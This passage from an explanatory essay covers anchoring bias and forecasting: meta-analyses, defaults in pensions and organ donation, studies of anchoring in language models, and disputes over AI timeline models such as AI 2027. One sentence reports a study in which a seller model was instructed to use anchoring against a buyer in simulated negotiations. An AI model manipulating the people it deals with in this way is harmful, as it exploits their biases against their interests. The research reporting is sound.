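The anchoring effect is much better established than any explanation of it. It may also have more than one cause, some of which fade within minutes while others last.

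### Where the effect shrinks

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, finds that high and low anchors move estimates apart by about 0.83 standard deviations on average. The effect stays large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But about 94 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect on any particular question.

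The large replications confirm that the basic effect is real. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people and found larger effects than the original study had. However, participants read, for example, that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, or less than 6,000. Both statements are true and narrow the range of possible answers, so some of the shift toward the anchors was reasonable.

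Numbers that people merely come across have much less effect, if any. Mussweiler and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which people copied out five pages of numbers around 4,500 and then gave higher estimates of how many students at their university would get cancer. But according to the psychology blog Replication Index, a replication of incidental anchoring found a statistically insignificant effect of only 0.04 standard deviations. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports reduced or null effects for incidental numbers, random numbers, and anchors that concern a different dimension from the estimate. The wheel of fortune therefore had an unusually strong effect for a random anchor. Much of what experimenters call anchoring may occur because people think, perhaps correctly, that the number is a hint.

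The evidence is mixed on whether incentives reduce anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates incentives with smaller effects, but it compares studies that differ in many other ways. The preregistered metastudy provides better evidence on this question because it assigned incentives at random. It found that they made little or no difference, as Tversky and Kahneman had also found.

The metastudy also found that anchors had less effect on people who felt they knew more about a subject. This is compatible with the result for the judges, because an expert in a field may still not know the quantity in question. An experienced judge knows a great deal about sentencing, but no fact settles whether a particular crime deserves 24 months or 32.

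### Prices

Anchoring matters more to economists if it changes what people will pay. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the highest price they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The digits in those two groups would average roughly 90 and 10, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.5.

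Later experiments mostly found weaker anchoring effects. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it, and found a moderate correlation between anchor and price, weaker than in the early studies.

*Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments* (Yoon and Fong, 2019) measured how long an anchor's effect on prices lasts. In the pilot study, 141 students each drew a card with a number from 0 to 99. They considered whether they would buy each of six items, such as a humidifier, for that many dollars, and then stated the most they would pay. Each extra dollar on the card raised the stated price by 20 cents.

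The students had a reason to answer truthfully. The experimenters drew a second random price for a few randomly chosen students, who bought the item at that price if it was below their stated maximum. Students who overstated their maximum risked paying too much, and those who understated it risked missing a bargain.

In the main study, 150 students completed three sessions over four or eight weeks. The anchor's effect fell sharply, then levelled off, and was still present after eight weeks. A second experiment ruled out the simplest explanation, that people remember their first answer and want to be consistent. The anchor influenced participants who first stated a price a week after seeing it just as much as it influenced those who stated one straight away.

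The effect of low and medium anchors was stable, but a week after seeing a high anchor, people offered about the same on average as people who had never seen one. Yoon and Fong suggest that an anchor's initial effect combines a short-lived distortion with a lasting change in how people value the item, which would explain why the effect drops early and then levels off.

### Default effects

A default is an option that takes effect if a person does nothing. It can influence people for reasons unrelated to estimation. Changing it takes effort, some people never notice it, and others read it as advice. The persistence share can still measure this influence, with the designer's chosen default as the starting value.

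In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42 per cent agreed, compared with 82 per cent when the default was to donate. With no default, 79 per cent agreed, so nearly all of the 40-point difference came from the default of not donating. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations across 58 data sets.

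The best-known real case is the American workplace pension. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported on a company that began to enrol new employees automatically. Of those employees, 86 per cent participated, compared with 49 per cent of similar employees who had had to sign up. Many of the new members also stayed at the default contribution of 3 per cent of pay, lower than some would probably have chosen.

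Those figures describe the first year or so. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues followed nine pension plans for longer. Employees who had not been enrolled automatically often joined later anyway. Many people changed jobs, sometimes before they had a right to the employer's contributions, and those who left withdrew much of the money. After accounting for this, Choi and colleagues estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6 per cent of income. Automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate add only another 0.3 per cent, because many employees opt out of them.

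A rise of 0.6 percentage points would be a persistence share of 0.2 if the default contribution were 3 per cent of pay. The persistence share for participation was 0.37 at the company Madrian and Shea studied. Both figures are correct, but a designer who cares about retirement savings needs the long-run figure, which an experiment that ends after a year cannot provide.

### Question design in expert forecasts

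A survey can influence a forecast even if nobody regards its numbers as hints. Tversky and Kahneman showed this by asking for the same belief in two ways. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group gave a value that they thought had a 10 or 90 per cent chance of being too high. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds that each was above or below the true value. If the format did not matter, the second group's odds should have been 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1.

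The first group was overconfident, since events it had in effect given a 10 per cent chance happened 24 per cent of the time. The second was slightly too cautious, giving an average chance of 34 per cent to events that happened 26 per cent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the first group started from a best estimate and adjusted it too little, while the second started from the value in the question or from even odds.

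Surveys of AI researchers use two question formats. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen by fixed years, and their answers implied later dates. The headline dates combine answers from both formats, so they depend partly on the weight the designers chose to give each format.

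The wording of the milestone mattered much more. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Another asked when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50 per cent date for that was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

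Different researchers answered the two questions, so few could notice the conflict. The question about occupations also came after questions about particular jobs, including one that asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have brought the hardest cases to mind, as selective recall would predict. Or respondents may have thought of an occupation as something with licences, customers and a trade union, even though the question was only about what machines could do. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that the forecast date depends on how the question is worded, so anyone who quotes only one of the dates is also reporting a choice of wording.

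The survey's questions about extinction produced a similar result. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question covered only cases where this happened because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent, even though the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one.

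Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to the format of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute compared two ways of asking members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was a few per cent when people answered in percentages, but well below one in a million when they completed the phrase "1 in X" with some rare events listed for comparison.

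The difference looks small in probability but is large in log-odds. Moving someone from one in a million to 3 per cent by Bayes' rule would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 30,000. One reason for the difference may be that 1 per cent feels like the smallest normal answer on a percentage scale, and people who want to say "almost impossible" have to type a row of zeros. But the examples in the other version are also anchors, since someone who has just read the odds of being struck by lightning may place extinction near them. The comparison changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributed. There is also no record of past human extinctions to show which median is closer to the truth.

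### When a number deserves weight

A high anchoring index is not always an error. Suppose a person's own uncertainty about a quantity has a standard deviation of τ, and they then see a figure from a source whose errors have a standard deviation of σ. By the formula for a normal prior, the weight they should give to the figure is

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Someone whose guess about the length of a river could easily be off by 600 km, and who reads a figure from a source that is typically off by 200 km, should give that figure a weight of 0.9. An experimenter who varied the figure would then measure an anchoring index of 0.9, even though the person had weighted the figure correctly. The typical error of a number from a wheel of fortune is in effect infinite, so its correct weight is 0. The anchoring error is the difference between the index and the correct weight, so it cannot be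 calculated from the index alone.

Mussweiler and colleagues describe estate agents who valued a house after reading a booklet that gave its asking price as either $65,900 or $83,900. The asking price influenced their valuations, but some influence was justified because a seller often knows something about a house that the booklet leaves out. The judges who were influenced by a computer science student's sentencing demand had much less justification, since such a demand contains almost no information about the right sentence.

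### Anchoring in language models

A language model has no memory of earlier attempts at a question, so an experimenter can ask it the same question thousands of times and measure anchoring easily. For the same reason, an anchor affects the model's answers only while it is in the prompt. In Yoon and Fong's study, by contrast, anchors still affected students after eight weeks.

How strongly an anchor affects a model's answer depends heavily on whether the model knows the answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly 0 because the model gave the answer it knew. On questions about invented quantities, which it could not know, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model roughly repeated the anchor. The comparable figure for people is about 0.49.

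Both results could be sensible under the formula above. A model that is sure of a fact has a τ near 0 and should ignore the anchor, while a model with no idea has a very large τ and should give almost full weight to the only number available. The paper suggests that using the anchor in the second case may be rational, but this justification fails if the prompt identifies the number as random.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, varied what the model was told about the number. For 50 factual questions, the anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. In one version the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and in another to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated the index in logarithms, so that doubling counts the same at any size. (On this scale, the index for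 the United Nations question is 0.31.) The high anchor was always 2.25 times the low one. The table shows results for the random numbers, with the last column calculated from the index:

| Model | Answer format | Index | High-anchor answer ÷ low-anchor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | One estimate | 0.95 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 8B | Five weighted estimates | 0.34 | 1.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | One estimate | 0.04 | 1.03 |
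| gpt-oss-120b | Five weighted estimates | 0.20 | 1.17 |

The small Qwen model's estimates almost completely followed numbers it had been told were random, which is harmful anchoring. Asking for five estimates and averaging them helped that model a great deal but made gpt-oss-120b worse, so a remedy for one model may harm another. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had low anchoring indices for random numbers, partly because newer models contain more factual knowledge. GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many questions correctly in a preliminary test that Jhang did not use it for a formal test of anchoring.

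A model's confidence seems to affect its resistance to anchors more than its accuracy does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong and shifted towards them when they were right but unsure. A model that resists anchors is therefore not necessarily trustworthy. These results are what one would expect if the weight on an anchor depends on τ, which measures the model's uncertainty rather than its error.

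Reasoning before answering may reduce anchoring in language models. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations, instructing a seller model to use anchoring against the buyer. Models trained to reason at length were less susceptible. Jhang cites contrary results by Lou and Sun, who found that stronger GPT models still anchored when told to reason step by step or to ignore the number. An opening offer also carries real information about the seller, so ignoring it completely would be a mistake.

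Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their tests. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured how anchors changed the probabilities that six open-source models gave to possible answers, and found mostly positive effects that varied widely in size. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 2,430 versions of what a researcher could call the same experiment, and the choice of version can lead to opposite conclusions about whether language models anchor.

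Jhang also tested defaults. The models read about someone facing an everyday choice between two options and gave the probability that one of them was better. Labelling an option as the status quo or as a pre-filled default, with a note that the label was random, had no confirmed effect, while advice from an independent person who had looked into the circumstances had a large effect. The models thus mostly distinguished uninformative labels from informative advice. However, they were judging somebody else's choice, so a default could not have influenced them through effort or inattention, as it can with people.

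Models can do less visible copying without becoming more accurate. In another of Jhang's experiments, models estimated probabilities from short stories that contained several percentages. When they had to answer on a scale smaller than 0 to 100, they were much less likely to repeat one of those percentages, but their answers were further from the correct ones.

### Forecasting models that see a market price

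A market price is the most useful anchor that a forecasting model is likely to be given. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that can take a starting estimate in its prompt. On questions that also have a prediction market, this estimate is the market price, which is the system's most powerful single input. On questions drawn from data series, it is the rate at which similar events happened in the past, such as 0.23 for an increase in recorded armed conflict and 0.00 for a tenfold spike. A language model can move away from a prior of exactly zero, which a strict Bayesian could never do, but a designer would do better to give it the unrounded figure.

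*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested whether adding the current human forecast to the prompt helped models change their own forecasts in the right direction after reading news. It found no measurable improvement and concluded that current models cannot make meaningful use of even strong outside signals. That conclusion seems too broad, because the models tested included one with only 1.5 billion parameters, and a human forecast of 60 per cent estimates the current probability but does not indicate whether the next news story should raise or lower it.

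The alternative is to keep the market price out of the prompt and combine it with the model's forecast afterwards. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system was more accurate than the market on one set of questions, where adding the price did not improve accuracy further. On a harder set from more liquid markets, the market was more accurate than the system, but the best combination gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone.

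A designer who shows a model the market price and then blends the model's forecast with that price counts the price twice. Suppose the market price is 0.60 and a model that has not seen it forecasts 0.30. A blend with one third of the weight on the model gives 0.50. If the model sees the price first and moves halfway towards it, to 0.45, the same blend gives 0.55. The market's effective weight has risen from two thirds to five sixths, though the designer didn't choose this. Any distortion in the price, such as the one that lasted for weeks after Rasooly and Rozzi's bets, would then affect the final forecast through both the model and the blend.

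## Forecasts about AI and the assumptions that set them

Human-level AI has never been built, so forecasters can't predict its arrival from past cases. They build models instead, and choose some of the settings by judgement. Two models with published settings show how strongly those choices can affect the forecast. One counts the years in which researchers failed to build such an AI, and the other extrapolates from a few years of rapid progress.

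### Years without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, uses a beta prior to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, and as cheaply. The estimate is the one that a hypothetical person should give if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much work researchers had done and that no one had built AGI yet.

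The method treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the very first trial would have produced AGI. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how slowly failures lower that estimate. The start date, usually 1956, determines how many failures there have been so far. The last input is the definition of a trial, which could be a calendar year or, say, a 1 per cent rise in the computing power behind the largest AI system. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

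$$\frac{1}{1/f+n/v}$$

With one virtual success, each failure adds 1 to the denominator. The table shows what the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 do to three values of f:

| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance, judged in 1956, of 70 failures in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/72 | 1.4% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 81% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 93% |

The ratio between the forecasts that began at 1/2 and 1/300 falls from 150 to about 5. The ratio between those that began at 1/300 and 1/1,000 falls only from 3.3 to 2.9.

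The last column explains the difference. Someone who started at 1/2 expected success almost at once, so 70 failures are a great surprise. Someone who started at 1/300 or 1/1,000 expected them. The likelihood ratio between these last two starting points is only 1.15, so the failures are weak evidence for one over the other. It would take 1,100 years of failure to bring the two forecasts within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

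The method also makes low priors strong. A beta prior with a mean of f and one virtual success has a concentration κ of 1/f, so it counts for 2 observations when f is 1/2 and for 1,000 when f is 1/1,000. The persistence share, measured in probability, is 0.02 for starting values of 1/2 and 1/300, and 0.76 for 1/300 and 1/1,000. More virtual successes also strengthen a prior. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which 100 failures lower a starting probability of 1/100 to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

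### Choosing the first-trial probability

The traditional choice is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible chance of success as equally likely at the start and so sets f at 1/2. Applied to AI at the end of 2020, it gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects the rule because it also implies that researchers in 1956 should have expected a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and 91 per cent within ten years.

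Davidson instead looks at comparable cases. Scientific fields took a median of 75 years to reach eleven ambitious goals they had set themselves, which suggests an f of about 1/300 after adjusting for the selection of successes. Mathematicians have about a 1/170 chance each year of settling a notable open conjecture, and the rarity of inventions that transform work suggests a ceiling for f of about 1/130. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on 1/300, with a preferred range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. That range gives a 1.5 to 8.9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

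Davidson's sensitivity analysis starts from Laplace's settings and changes one input at a time:

| Input changed | Range tried | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual successes | 0.5 to 1 | 11% to 20% |
| Start date | 1800 to 2000 | 7% to 43% |
| Definition of a trial | several, including a researcher-year | 14% to 71% |
| First-trial probability | 1/10,000 to 1/2 | 0.1% to 20% |

Davidson warns that the percentages are untrustworthy because an f of 1/2 is far too high. Once f is below 1/100, failures change the estimate so little that the start date and the number of virtual successes hardly matter, but the definition of a trial still does. With central settings, counting trials by calendar year gives 4 per cent, counting them by growth in research effort gives 8 per cent, and counting them by growth in computing power gives 15 per cent. The last two are higher because research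 effort and computing power were both growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036. The computing power estimate is also higher because it allows for a later start date.

The final estimate of 8 per cent is an average over these definitions, with some weight on AGI being impossible. Davidson set the weights by intuition, and other choices that Davidson finds plausible give anything from 1 to 18 per cent.

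In a broadly sympathetic explainer, Epoch AI notes that the method depends very heavily on f, which in turn depends on a subjective choice of comparable cases. Some of Davidson's reviewers proposed other comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation, which would imply a much lower f.

Davidson also acknowledges that the method ignores how close researchers are to their goal. Between the end of 2020 and 2026, AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous conjectures. The method counts those years as six more failures, which lower the yearly chance of AGI from 1/364 to 1/370 when f is 1/300. Davidson meant forecasters to start from the method's result and then add such evidence. The result is useful as a starting point because it shows that decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. By this method, anyone who gave AGI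 much less than a 5 per cent chance by 2036 must have started out expecting it to take hundreds or thousands of years.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group also published a model forecasting when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of an AI company's programmers many times faster and more cheaply. It chose the story's date before finishing the model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

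The simpler of the model's two versions extends the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a given success rate, here 80 per cent. The simulated horizon starts at 15 minutes and grows until it reaches the length the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years and a colleague chose six weeks.

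The model allows several growth curves. On one of them, to which the forecasters gave a probability of 40 to 45 per cent, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first n take

$$4.5\left(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{\,n-1}\right)=45\left(1-0.9^{\,n}\right)\ \text{months}$$

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the horizon reaches infinity then wherever it started. The table compares this curve with steady doublings every 4.5 months, counting a year as 2,000 working hours:

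| Starting horizon | Time to a 10-year horizon, shortening doublings | Time to a 10-year horizon, steady doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 months | 234 months |

Making the starting system 60 billion times worse delays the result by eight months on one curve and by more than 13 years on the other.

This property is central to *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist. A Reddit user had rerun the full model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The full model mixes the growth curves and draws many of its settings at random. The most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

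titotal also argues that the data could not have selected this curve. METR's graph had 11 data points. titotal fitted them with a shortening-doublings curve and with another accelerating curve, each with three adjustable settings, and could see almost no difference in fit. Yet by 2030 the first predicts an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible story about which points to trust, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

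Even the branch labelled exponential grows faster than exponentially, because the forecasters separately assumed that AI would increasingly help with AI research. titotal applied that assumption to earlier years and found it implied that research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated the actual gain from AI tools at 3 to 30 per cent.

### The authors' reply

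Lifland replied that the model did respond to the starting horizon, since the medians in such tests ranged from 2027 to 2035. The most common date stayed near 2027 partly because the team expected investment and computing power to grow more slowly from about 2029. Lifland later conceded that the results for very short starting horizons were unreasonable. If the horizon had really been that short, the team would have given the accelerating curve much less probability, so they had in effect fitted that probability to the horizon at the time.

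Both descriptions of the model are accurate. If 45 per cent of the runs reach the threshold within a few years whatever the starting point, the early part of the forecast can barely move. The median can move, because it also depends on when the fastest of the remaining runs reach the threshold, but only another 5 per cent of all runs have to do so.

The authors also gave two conceptual arguments for the curve. First, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to take less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Second, an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would seem to have no finite horizon, so the trend should bend upwards at some point. titotal doubts that the first argument applies to language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than week-long ones. A reader of the AI Futures Project's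 blog objected to the second argument on the grounds that even a superintelligence is a finite system, so its horizon might grow from 100 years to 10,000 but would still be finite.

These arguments make some acceleration plausible, but they do not justify choosing 10 per cent. If each doubling were 5 per cent shorter than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15 per cent it would do so after 30. The original model included no uncertainty about this setting. A steady exponential also needs a defence, because it sets the shortening at exactly zero and the form of a model acts as a prior. METR defended it on the grounds that a simple curve suits so few data points.

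The authors dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, agreed to correct a misleading graph and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they kept the accelerating curve. They said they would have liked more empirical support but could not get it for every factor they thought important.

### Later versions of the model

A revision in mid-2025 gave the shortening rate a range of values and moved Lifland's forecasts about two years later. The larger change came with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December. With Lifland's middle settings and the accelerating curve, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The team broke the five years down roughly as follows:

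| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller boost from AI that helps with AI research | 2 years |
| New estimates for existing settings, mostly about horizon growth | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Part of the first delay came from fixing a bug. The team said that improvements in modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. A reader who saw only the two dates might have thought that AI progress had slowed sharply.

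The shape of the curve still mattered a lot. The new model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would give up all its human programmers to keep. Kokotajlo reported that replacing the accelerating curve with a pure exponential delayed this milestone by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the new model and singles out the one that controls whether doublings get easier. Changing that parameter alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, which makes it easier to see what each one does.

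New data did change the next forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Horizons had grown faster than either expected, so they cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, after a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him.

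The two forecasters still disagreed by about two years, and Lifland used the model to find out why. Replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time with Lifland's moved the forecast for the automated coder from June to October 2028. Replacing Kokotajlo's required horizon of one year with Lifland's 125 years then moved it to December 2029, a month from Lifland's own result, as Lifland reported on the AI Futures Project's blog. Going from one year to 125 takes seven more doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would take 31 months, but in the model they take 14 because later doublings are faster. The assumed acceleration therefore also removes much of the effect that the disagreement about the required horizon would otherwise have on the forecast date.

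*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reduced the weight on time horizons. The team accepted that nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would do, and that people disagreed strongly about the curve. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A simple version of the method assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles every D months. If uplift is u today and an automated coder corresponds to U, the wait is

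$$D\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}\ \text{months}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The next table changes one of them at a time, using other figures that the update mentions:

| Estimate changed | Wait for an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
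| Current uplift of 4 | 13 months |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 months |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 months |

Over this range, the current uplift matters most. The figure of 4 is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The figures of 1.04 and 1.2 come from a study by METR, which thinks they are biased downwards because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. This uncertainty is easier to reduce than uncertainty about the shape of a curve years from now, because researchers could run a larger and better-designed study today.

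Forecasts of what happens after the automated coder depend on a different judgement. Lifland says by far the most important parameter for this stage is how quickly AI improves at research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments. Putting Lifland's value into Kokotajlo's model lengthens the path from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

The update also forecast when the automated coder would arrive from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a weak reason, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods, so the forecasts may share an error. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at results while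 choosing the settings.

Shared evidence has not brought Kokotajlo and Lifland much closer either. Between December and April, both of their medians moved earlier by about a year and a half, but the gap stayed at around two years. After the April update, a reader pointed out that the two had not converged, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models completed tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months. METR's 2019 to 2025 trend of one doubling every seven months would have produced 2.9, steady doublings every 4.5 months 4.4, and the curve in which each doubling is 10 per cent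 shorter than the last 5.6. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks and the AI 2027 model used horizons at an 80 per cent success rate.

Horizons clearly grew faster than the old trend, as AI 2027 predicted, but these figures hardly test the 10 per cent assumption. If the measured growth could easily be off by a factor of two, they favour the steady curve over the accelerating one by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. If the first doubling took 5 months instead of 4.5, the accelerating curve would predict 4.8 doublings, which matches METR's measurement. The curves would be far apart after 40 months, when steady doublings every 4.5 months would have multiplied the horizon by about 500 and the accelerating curve by about 2 million.

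Forecasts of other quantities have also mostly been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, did worst. AI experts were closer but still expected too little progress, and only company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

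The AI 2027 scenario erred in the opposite direction, but by less than many of these forecasts. By the team's own grading in mid-2026, events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures chosen and how they are combined. At 75 per cent of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

A correct forecast like this doesn't confirm the assumptions behind it, because different assumptions can lead to the same date. One forecaster might expect steady doublings every four months and think a superhuman coder needs a six-week horizon. Starting from a 15-minute horizon, that forecaster would predict a superhuman coder in 40 months. Another who uses the accelerating curve and thinks the required horizon is 125 years would also predict 40 months. If the superhuman coder arrives on time, both were right about the date, but at least one was wrong about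 how AI would get there. Someone who then used a wrong assumption to predict the next milestone could be off by years.

An assumption with little support can also turn out to be true. In 2025 the evidence for faster horizon growth came from a handful of recent models, and titotal was right that it might have been a blip, though it turned out not to be. But a single shift to a faster rate would explain the growth as well as a continuing acceleration does. Kokotajlo leaned towards this explanation in December 2025, because AI companies had begun spending much more on reinforcement learning in 2024 and could not keep increasing that spending at the same rate.

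Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s by comparing the speed of computers with estimates of the brain's. The AI Futures Project thinks these predictions have held up well relative to others made at the time. The comparison was still weak evidence, because human-level AI also requires someone to find the right way to program or train a fast enough computer. Two forecasts are too few to tell whether Kurzweil and Legg judged that part well or were lucky.

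### Polls and fundamentals in an election forecast

Election forecasters face a similar choice between current data and a prior. In July 2024 the US website FiveThirtyEight gave President Joe Biden roughly an even chance of re-election, although Donald Trump led national polls by two or three points after a debate in which Biden had performed badly. The site's model combined polls with "fundamentals", such as economic growth and incumbency. The fundamentals favoured Biden, and the model weighted them heavily in July. Nate Silver, the site's founder, who had since left, argued that the polls had little effect on the model's forecast. His own model gave Biden a much lower chance.

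G. Elliott Morris, who led the FiveThirtyEight team, defended the weighting by arguing that summer polls have often been far from the November result, so a model should give polls less weight in the summer and more as the election approaches. This is the same rule as weighting an anchor by the squared typical errors, because the fundamentals get more weight when the polls are less reliable.

In an example with invented but realistic numbers, the fundamentals put Biden 2 points ahead, with a typical error of 6, and the polls put Trump 2.5 points ahead. If July polls also have a typical error of 6, the two get equal weight and the forecast is almost a tie, with Trump ahead by 0.25. If the polls' typical error is 4, the weight on the fundamentals falls to 0.31 and Trump leads by 1.1. By the eve of the election, with a typical polling error of 3, the weight on the fundamentals is 0.2 and Trump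 leads by 1.6.

The dispute was therefore largely about how far July polls usually miss. Only 19 presidential elections took place from 1948 to 2020, too few to settle the matter, so each modeller's judgement had a large effect on the forecast. The 2024 election could not settle it either, because Biden withdrew on 21 July, FiveThirtyEight suspended its forecast, and Trump defeated Kamala Harris in November. Even if Biden had stayed in and lost, that result would have been compatible with a forecast giving him an even chance.

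## How to audit what came from the designer

The dispute over FiveThirtyEight's model was about how much of a forecast should come from a prior and how much from current data. An auditor often can't give a single correct percentage for the actual split in a finished forecast, because the effect of the prior can depend on the data, and vice versa.

### Two priors and two datasets

The two analysts of the drug trial start from response rates of 0.4 and 0.7, each with a κ of 10. Suppose there are two possible trials of 20 patients, one with 11 responders and one with 17. The four possible estimates are:

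| Prior mean | 11 of 20 respond | 17 of 20 respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

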